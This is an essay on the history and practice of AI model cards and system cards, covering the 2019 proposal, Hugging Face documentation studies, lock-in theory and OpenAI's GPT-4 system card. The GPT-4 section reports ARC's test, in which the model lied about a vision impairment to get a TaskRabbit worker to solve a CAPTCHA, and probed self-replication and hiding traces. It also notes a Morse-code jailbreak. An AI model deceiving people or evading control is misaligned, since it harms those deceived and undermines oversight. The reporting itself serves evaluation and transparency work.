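# Model cards and system cards: how voluntary AI disclosure became an expected practice

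## What model cards and system cards are, and how a practice becomes a requirement

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, stating what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. A system card is a longer document that covers the model as deployed, including the safeguards around it, and focuses mainly on risks and safety tests. Researchers proposed the model card in 2019, when no law required one. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that release the most capable models to publish a report on them. Companies can comply by putting the required information in a system card or model card.

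### Inside a recent card

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card on September 22, 2026. The *System Card* (2026) opens with a summary of the model's dangers by field. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and keeps it behind the same biological safeguards as two earlier models. The company sees no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities for cyberattacks. It judges Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its own researchers and engineers, and says in one sentence that external testing pointed the same way. The card also reports that when tested as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though Anthropic ran those tests without the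 extra safeguards it uses in production.

The model's seller wrote all of this and decided which results would count as dangerous. How much a reader has to trust the seller depends partly on the kind of test.

Many of the numbers in a card come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. The comparison is unreliable if a model was trained on the test tasks. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected its description of the model's training data. It had first said that it trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, but the data was a reshuffled mix that also included the public test set. Anthropic replaced the chart of public-test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. Readers outside the company were unlikely to spot the mistake, since only Anthropic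 knew what was in the training data.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. A common aim is a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The results depend on who attacks and for how long, so a report of no serious jailbreaks is not very informative unless the developer also describes the effort.

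A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. OpenAI's Astra card has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a research organisation that specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Both looked at alignment, which is roughly whether the model does what its developers and users intend. Going by the contents list, the alignment chapter runs from page 20 to page 43 and the outside evaluations begin on page 41, so they are a small part of the chapter. OpenAI publishes them in its own document.

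### Two names and several kinds of reader

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes model cards from system cards by what they cover. A model card covers a single model, including its intended uses, foreseeable misuses, performance across different groups and conditions, and the data behind it. A system card covers a whole system, often several models working together on one task. When Meta presented its own system cards in February 2022, it explained that the same image classifier can be used in a system that flags harmful content or one that recommends posts, so a card on the classifier alone would give readers little information about either system. OpenAI similarly told NTIA that a system's effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

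Developers use the two names inconsistently, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. In February 2026, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and noted the change in the changelog. Four days later, in the same changelog, it called the Opus 4.5 document a model card, although that document's cover reads "System Card".

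People also disagree about who the cards are for. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, told NTIA that it had a model's prospective users in mind. Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the average person to understand them. Researchers at Berkeley replied, in effect, that long cards serve neither users nor the people AI systems affect. The most visible readers today are specialists. After OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through it section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He skipped a good deal, remarking that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect.

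### From habit to duty

A disclosure norm is an expectation that certain information will be published, whether or not a law requires it. Those who do not publish it face criticism or penalties. Several things can turn a voluntary habit into a norm, and then into law.

The simplest way a practice becomes a requirement is through imitation. NTIA found that the documents Google, OpenAI and Meta published for PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all cited the same 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. But developers disclosed different amounts of detail. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67 percent from a web collection called CCNet. For Llama 2, a few months later, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. BigScience, a research project, published a short model card for its BLOOMZ model and a separate, detailed card on the dataset.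 NTIA complained that such differences prevent readers from comparing models or distinguishing what a developer is hiding from what it does not know.

A public commitment is harder to abandon than a habit, because outsiders can quote it. In July 2023, seven US companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Companies also make commitments in the cards themselves, where the wording matters. For example, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card after misstating a commitment from the previous card. It had described the commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, when the original covered "all future frontier models".

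Outsiders can then compare what each company publishes. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a recent and playful example, turns the laboratories' documents into trading cards so that people can view models side by side and look for gaps in the reporting. Such scoring makes omissions visible and gives companies a reason to imitate the documents that score well.

Public criticism helps enforce the practice. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for stating plainly that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he was harsher on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross one of its thresholds for autonomy risk. He set that conclusion against an estimate published a few days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic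 by a factor of about 1.9. METR's estimate referred to a different, internal model, which weakens his objection, though he considers the two models reasonably close in capability. He could make the comparison only because Anthropic had published its conclusion.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes system and model cards as an emerging "best practice". It also casts doubt on whether self-governance is enough, because voluntary codes rarely produce accountability without audits or sanctions. Part of its evidence is a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles. Those are mostly statements of values, and false claims are easier to detect in a dated document with test scores, so the finding may apply only in part to system and model cards.

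Finally, legislators can write the practice into law. Several commenters to NTIA wanted a smaller step, with the government helping to develop standards for such documents. The steps can also come in a different order. The European Parliament voted in favor of requiring documentation from the makers of large general models in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 appeared and before the White House promises.

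The main dates are these:

- **January 2019:** Mitchell and colleagues propose the model card.
- **February 2022:** Meta presents system cards for its AI systems.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card.
- **July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **March 2024:** NTIA reports that developers' cards vary too much for useful comparison.
- **May 2024:** Companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, their policies on dangerous capabilities.
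- **July 2025:** The European Union receives its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- **September to November 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic publish the cards for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2.

### Lock-in and its critics

Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because changing it has become costly, even if a better one exists. The standard example is the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) set out to explain why keyboards still begin with the letters QWERTY. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had arrived at a similar order while trying to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. By the 1890s, better mechanisms had removed the reason for that order and rival machines had more sensible layouts, yet manufacturers converged on QWERTY. Its lead had been tiny,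 with perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

David starts his explanation with touch typing, which its teachers adapted to QWERTY from the beginning. A typist's skill is useful only on a matching keyboard, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to offices, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning, so the whole system became cheaper as it grew. Retraining people was expensive, while altering machines was getting cheaper, so makers fitted the machines to the typists. David compares the process to repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. In a version with unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share tends to 100 percent, but nobody can know at the start which colour.

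Arthur gave the idea a general form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), and Puffert reproduces the numbers in *Path Dependence*. People arrive one at a time and choose between techniques A and B. Each person gets 10 points from the technique they prefer or 8 from the other, plus one point for every ten people who have already adopted the one they choose. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, someone who prefers B will still choose A when 8 + *a*/10 is greater than 10 + *b*/10. This happens once A leads by more than 20 adopters, and everyone chooses A from then on.

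Neither technique is better overall in that example, but in another of Arthur's examples, one is. Technique A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three. Past 30 adoptions B would be the better choice, and at 90 it would be worth 31 points, compared with 19 for A at the same number. But the first person to choose compares 10 with 4 and takes A, and so does everyone after.

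A document format can become locked in even though it is a convention and doesn't depend on a machine. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument about lock-in to conventions and organisations. He argued that people coordinate by expecting the same things of one another, and that an organisation's channels and codes for passing on information resemble long-lived equipment.

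Later research has cast doubt on the typewriter story. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to their users' needs.

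The deeper objection is that a choice's persistence does not prove it was a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that an early choice may last because it was as good as any other. It may also turn out to be worse in a way that nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not a mistake. History shows an avoidable error only where people knew of a better, feasible option and did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare in markets, since someone usually stands to profit from fixing them. They are more cautious outside markets, writing in a later survey that "in nonmarket contexts less is known" (Margolis and Liebowitz 1998). That caution applies to system cards, since nobody sells them.

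Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor, and that an outcome can be badly inefficient even when no single party can afford to change it. His best example is the small British coal wagon. By one historian's estimate, replacing the wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent, but they stayed in use until the state nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. This was partly because regulations that had once sensibly protected the wagons' owners later made it too expensive for the railways to scrap them.

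### Three questions for the cases

Cards may not be subject to lock-in, because a developer can add a chapter to a card far more easily than an office could retrain its typists to use a keyboard other than QWERTY. Lock-in could still arise because readers want to compare this year's card with last year's, companies build teams and test suites around particular chapters, and a law can refer to the document by name. The dispute over QWERTY suggests questions to ask about each of these possible causes.

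1. What stayed in the document, and what dropped out? Without persistence there is nothing to explain.
2. Was an alternative available at the time, and why did it lose? This is Liebowitz and Margolis's test, and a format that merely lasted does not pass it.
3. Did later rules copy the form? If they did, leaving it may now require a change in the law, as with the coal wagons.

The answers depend on which document counts as the early one. The 2019 model card was short and centred on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. The 2023 GPT-4 system card was about risks and red-teaming. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for a description of the training data, whereas OpenAI declined to say in its GPT-4 technical report how it had built its dataset. A developer that says little about its data today therefore departs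 from the 2019 format but follows the 2023 one.

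## The 2019 model card proposal and its use on Hugging Face

Before model cards, a company could release a trained model and say almost nothing about where it performed poorly, so the people affected were often the first to find out. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. A buyer would have learned little about these errors from the documentation, if there was any.

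"Model Cards for Model Reporting" appeared online in late 2018 and was presented at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. Eight of its nine authors listed Google addresses. The paper pointed out that older industries had also failed to test their products for different groups of people. Carmakers' crash tests, for example, included dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

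"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. The card was meant to help other developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and the people a model affects, who might use it to seek redress. If cards became standard, prospective users could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy.

### The nine sections

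1. *Model details* covers who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is, its licence and where to send questions. With the version number, users can match a known bug to the right release. The developer's name helps them spot conflicts of interest.
2. *Intended use* covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. The authors borrowed the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is that a model should not be used on very short texts.
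3. *Factors* are the things that might change how well the model works, including groups of people, equipment and surroundings. A face detector may do worse in low light, for instance. The developer lists the factors that probably matter and the ones it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists.
4. *Metrics* are the measures of performance, with reasons for choosing them. The choice depends on whose interests count. The operator of a surveillance system worries about missed faces, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms.
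5. *Evaluation data* describes the test sets and why the developer chose them. They should include public data, so that others can use it too, and difficult cases as well as typical ones.
6. *Training data* should ideally get the same amount of detail. Where that is impossible, the authors ask for at least the distribution of groups in the data.
7. *Quantitative analyses* gives the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.
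8. *Ethical considerations* covers sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms and what the developer did about them. A developer who cannot estimate a risk should say that it considered the risk and that the size remains unknown.
9. *Caveats and recommendations* is for anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques in the model details section, and it allowed that training data might be proprietary too. One of its two example cards lists the training data as proprietary, though it adds that the data included comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, labelled by crowdworkers. OpenAI went further in 2023 by not describing GPT-4's dataset, but the 2019 format had never required full disclosure of training data.

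### Why an average is not enough

The paper's first example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, illustrates disaggregated evaluation. The card reports four kinds of error for each combination of age group and gender, measured on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos. In the formulas below, TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect "smiling" labels, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect "not smiling" labels.

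| Error rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How many unsmiling faces did the model label as smiling? |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | How many smiling faces did it miss? |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | How many of its "smiling" labels were wrong? |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | How many of its "not smiling" labels were wrong? |

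According to the card, all the error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so a "smiling" label was least reliable for them. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed a larger share of their smiles.

An average could hide the problem with older men. Suppose that in a set of photos the false discovery rate is 14 percent for older men and 4 percent for everyone else, the two ends of the card's range.

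| Group | Photos labelled "smiling" | Wrong labels | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Younger men | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Older women | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Older men | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall rate of 5 percent looks fine because the set includes few older men. The rate is 6.5 percent for all men and 7.3 percent for all older people, so breaking the results down by gender or age alone gives only about half the rate for older men.

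Checking gender and age separately can even make a model appear to treat everyone alike. If the four groups were the same size, and the rate was 14 percent for younger men and older women but 4 percent for younger women and older men, then men, women, younger people and older people would all have a rate of 9 percent. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, similarly warns that results for a racial group may look equitable overall while race and gender together reveal a bias.

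Mitchell and colleagues took this point from legal scholarship on intersectionality, the study of how characteristics such as race and gender combine. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so Black women got neither job.

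The second example card, for a model that scores how "toxic" a comment is, shows the risk of relying on an overall result. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built the model for a comment-moderation service called Perspective. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model performed well on its test set, and Jigsaw had audited the training labels. Users still found that it gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned people's identities. Fortune (2017) relayed a report that "I am a gay black woman" had scored 87 percent for toxicity.

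For the card, Mitchell and colleagues put different identity terms into artificial sentences and measured how well the model separated toxic from non-toxic comments for each term. Version 1 did poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed more evenly across the terms. The researchers suggest that a card at launch might have helped catch the problem earlier, but they concede that their test sentences covered only a narrow set of comments.

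AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* has another example from Perspective. A polite sentence beginning "As a Black woman" scored 32 percent, and the same sentence beginning "As a French man" scored 3 percent. The openings differ in two ways, so the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to race, gender or the combination. Finding out would require testing the full grid of groups that the paper recommends.

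But filling in the grid takes a lot of work, because someone has to record each person's group. The smile detector's card has no results for race or skin type, and it uses only two genders, which annotators judged from people's appearance. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that suitable test sets were not yet common and that it is not always clear whether a dataset should label people by race or gender.

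### Precursors, and the problem of honesty

Model cards were one of several documentation proposals from around 2018. Datasheets for Datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, adapted the sheets that electronics makers supply with components. Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper. The Dataset Nutrition Label borrowed its format from food packaging. IBM's FactSheets for AI services followed the "supplier's declaration of conformity", in which a supplier vouches for its own product. Datasheets and nutrition labels describe data, whereas a model card describes the trained model. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish model cards and dataset documentation together.

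All of these proposals rely on what the maker chooses to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". Although their paper aimed to standardise ethical reporting, they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent them from misleading readers, deliberately or not.

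In 2018, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" therefore already recommended supplementing these developer-written documents with other tools, including third-party audits, adversarial testing (now called red-teaming) and feedback from a wider range of users. The paper also assumed that a careful review had already found the benefits of releasing the model to outweigh the risks. The card was meant to inform people about a model that had passed this review, and none of its nine sections is for justifying the release.

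### Tools that fill in the card

Google's first public cards covered its open-source MediaPipe models and two commercial services, for face detection and object detection, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Model Card Toolkit to promote AI model transparency*. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) presented software to reduce the considerable work of writing cards. The toolkit automatically filled in some of its fixed fields, such as the distribution of classes in the data and the performance statistics, from records of the training process. The developer then chose which metrics and charts to display, and wrote the parts on intended use, limitations and ethics by hand.

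This made the technical parts of a card quick to complete, but the parts that need judgement still took time. The team behind AllenNLP, a software library for language research, also saw a risk in filling out cards mechanically when it built the 2019 format into its code. In the *model_card* documentation, the team told developers to leave a field empty rather than fill it for the sake of filling it.

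Hugging Face did the most to spread the format. Every model on the site has its own repository, and the site displays the repository's README file, where developers usually put notes on their software, as the model card. A block of structured data at the top of the card can hold details such as the licence and datasets, and the rest is free text. The site's guidelines recommend sections on training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, how to cite the model and how to get started with it, but developers can upload a model with a one-line card or no card. The nine sections in the 2019 proposal did not include one on environmental impact.

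### What developers wrote on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early study of these cards. Two of its eight authors worked at Hugging Face. The study covered all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of October 1, 2022, of which 32,111, or about 43 percent, had cards. Those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. They did the same for the 100 most downloaded models that had cards.

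| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can show that a section exists, but not whether it is accurate or useful, so the study also sorted the sentences in four of the sections by topic. Training was the section most often filled in, at 74 percent of cards, and its most common topic was settings such as the number of passes over the data. Only about a third of training sections described the training data itself, or roughly a quarter of all cards. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a lower figure from Pepe and colleagues, who found that 14 percent of 159,000 Hugging Face models disclosed their training datasets.

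Automation explains part of the pattern. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 used text taken directly from the templates of two model-building tools. Developers may have written the section themselves in the other 97, out of more than 32,000 cards in total. Over time, training and environmental sections appeared in a growing share of cards, while the other sections appeared in a shrinking share. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards have no equivalent of the peer reviewers who push for a balanced account in scientific papers.

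### Does a better card attract users?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether detailed cards affect downloads. From the 5,000 most downloaded models, they picked 42 that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A coauthor who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models got no new cards.

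Downloads go up and down for many reasons, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in downloads for models with new cards) − (change for control models)

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0 percent for the models with new cards (95 percent confidence interval, 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 percent with new cards and 2.4 percent without, so the estimated effect was about zero.

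The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have muted the effect in the first batch. I don't find this convincing as stated, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, and the control models were measured over the same holiday.

The sample was also small, as the authors acknowledge, and downloads are only a rough measure of a card's value. A card that warns people off an unsuitable use does what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, but it might reduce downloads.

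Later evidence on popularity comes from a larger sample but is only correlational. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with the 2,669,509 public repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026, and excluded recent uploads, small repositories and models with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. The most popular tenth had longer cards than the bottom 80 percent, with more code examples and more links to software and papers. Well-resourced teams probably produce both better models and longer cards, so the study does not show whether the cards attract users.

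### More cards, thinner cards

The 2022 figures are out of date because the site has grown so much. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models and found cards for 67 percent of them, up from 43 percent in the earlier study. The median card had 238 words. The mean was higher, at 436, because of a few extremely long cards, the longest of which had about 2.8 million words.

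Nearly all of the most prominent models now have model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that 993 of the top 1,000 models in its sample had one.

Laufer and colleagues also found that "documentation thins" as developers build on one another's models. Many models on the site are derivatives, which developers make by training an existing model further or compressing it. On average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the derivative's. About 30 percent of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

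A short card for a derivative model can be adequate, since much of the background is in the original model's card. But further training can change how a model behaves, so test results for the original may no longer hold. The second example card from 2018 similarly showed large differences between two versions of the same toxicity model.

### Which of the nine sections survived

Of the proposal's sections, model details and training data have been best preserved, mostly as technical facts that software can fill in. Metrics and evaluation data are common in the cards of well-known models and much rarer elsewhere, so estimates depend heavily on the sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent of them, while Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4 percent of the 32,111 cards they searched.

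Developers partly adopted the proposal's section on intended use. They usually explain what a model does, but are less likely to explain what it should not do. About 60 percent of the cards in the *Atlas* sample listed out-of-scope uses. In the larger study, only 8.1 percent of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable applications.

Caveats and recommendations became the limitations section, which most developers leave out. Developers include ethical considerations even less often. *When Models Meet Users* cites a study that found ethical information for fewer than 10 percent of models.

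Developers made the least use of factors and quantitative analyses, the two sections that contained the disaggregated evaluation. Liang and colleagues did not search for either section. The evaluation results they read in developers' cards tended to be single scores for a whole test set, the kind of average that Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to replace.

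## OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on March 14, 2023, along with a system card. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes in about 60 pages what could go wrong when people use the model and what the company had done about it.

### Where the name came from

OpenAI's earlier cards were short model cards for GPT-2, GPT-3 and, in 2021, a component of its first DALL·E image generator. In the DALL·E card, which is about two kilobytes long, OpenAI described the component, told readers where to send questions, and listed intended and out-of-scope uses, largely following the 2019 proposal.

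Meta introduced its system card in February 2022. The first example, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), explains how Instagram orders the posts in a person's feed. Meta hoped that both experts and ordinary users would understand the card, but also warned that it might mislead them. The ranking system changes constantly, and because Meta keeps testing new features, one card may not fit every user. A single wrong word can make a simplified explanation misleading, while a very detailed one could help attackers. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would publish 22 such cards on the ranking systems of Facebook and Instagram.

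In April 2022, OpenAI used the name "system card" for a document about risks, "DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations". A link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the file was named "system-card.md". The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, preserves the document's opening lines. In them, OpenAI promises initial findings on the image generator's potential risks and on measures against them.

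The timing was new for OpenAI too. With GPT-3, scholars had looked for bias while some companies were already using the model commercially. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team conceded that "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page describes a preview for a limited number of trusted users, followed by a wider beta release in July 2022.

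In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI credits the 2019 paper, Meta's system cards and the DALL·E 2 document. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, describes an alternative proposed by Gursoy and Kakadiaris, whose "system cards" would be scorecards from formal audits of AI systems used in public policy. OpenAI kept the older arrangement, in which the developer writes about its own product.

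### Twelve risks and more than fifty experts

OpenAI organised the findings under twelve headings:

- hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements
- harmful content
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, which include bias
- disinformation and influence operations
- conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, such as seeking power
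- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration, meaning a race between developers that lowers safety standards
- overreliance by users

OpenAI did not claim that this was the best way to divide up the subject, and it acknowledged in a footnote that this disclaimer "doesn't prevent [the list] from valorizing some perspectives and framings". The same caution applies to any list that later authors might copy.

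OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI ran the red-teaming in rounds. It guessed which areas were most dangerous, had people test them, adjusted the model or the plan, and tested again.

OpenAI acknowledged that this selection could bias the results. Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience. The company thought its recruitment probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. The acknowledgements name 41 testers but do not match them to the risks they examined.

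The experts also had access only to early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI's own staff adversarially tested the launch version on March 10, four days before its release.

### Before and after safety training

The card's most distinctive feature is its side-by-side answers from two versions of the model to the same prompts. OpenAI had trained "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions, and had given "GPT-4-launch" further training to be helpful and harmless.

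OpenAI describes the further training in some detail. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then rewarded GPT-4 for answers that this model scored highly. For refusals, OpenAI also had a copy of GPT-4 use a written rubric to classify each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. GPT-4 received an additional reward, based on these classifications, for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

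In most of the pairs, the early version complies and the launch version declines. When asked where to buy unlicensed guns, for example, the early version suggests websites and the launch version refuses. But OpenAI also included some of the launch version's failures. It still wrote a thinly veiled antisemitic statement when asked for one that Twitter would not remove. When asked for a program that rates attractiveness by race and gender, it gave a warning and then started writing the program.

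Willison (2023), a software developer, singled out the before-and-after examples as particularly interesting in notes from the day of the release, *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*. The examples are easy to grasp, but OpenAI says it cherry-picked them, so they cannot show how often either version misbehaves.

Many of the card's statistics compare GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time on a public set of prompts, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. It also reports that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. These figures show that GPT-4 behaved better than GPT-3.5, but isolating the effect of the safety training would require the same rates for GPT-4-early.

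OpenAI has edited the card since publishing it. The copy on its website describes how requests in Morse code got GPT-4 to generate images through DALL·E 3 after it had refused the same requests in English. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* dates from October 2023, so this passage cannot have been in the original GPT-4 card, although nothing in the passage marks it as an addition.

### The test of autonomous abilities

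OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to OpenAI, ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC examined whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

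ARC tested parts of this separately, including a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the current one. In the best-known example, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model, which had been prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

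ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall task. The story of the worker shows that the model could produce a useful lie as one step of a plan, but OpenAI doesn't say how much the researchers helped with the other steps or how often the model failed at them.

ARC tested earlier versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further for the task. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

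Samadi praises the card for leaving this question open. It does so in the chapter on the test, but less so in the introduction, where OpenAI writes that "the current model" is probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. Someone who read only the introduction would think ARC had tested the model that OpenAI was selling.

### What readers learn about weapons

Readers can check only part of what the chapter on weapons reports. Red-teamers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without reducing accuracy.

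OpenAI concluded that the main danger was quicker access to information that is public but hard to find. It expected the model to be most useful to people without formal scientific training. GPT-4 could suggest vulnerable targets and comment on a user's plan for acquiring materials, but its answers were often too vague to use, and longer ones contained more mistakes. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Information alone would not be enough to build a weapon, because the materials and equipment are hard to obtain.

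The chapter leaves out most of what another researcher would need to assess these findings:

- **Attempts.** OpenAI does not give the number of questions, or how many times the testers tried to get a new substance out of the model.
- **Testers.** It does not say how many people took part. They were experts, and there is no mention of trials with untrained people, although the conclusion is about them.
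- **Time saved.** There is no average, and no figure for how long the research took with a search engine. "Several hours" could come from one unusual question.
- **Version.** The text refers only to "GPT-4" or "the model". Since the outside experts worked with earlier versions, readers cannot tell how much of the time saving survived the safety training.

The only exchange printed in the chapter is harmless. The launch version names a public database that holds the genetic sequences of anthrax toxins.

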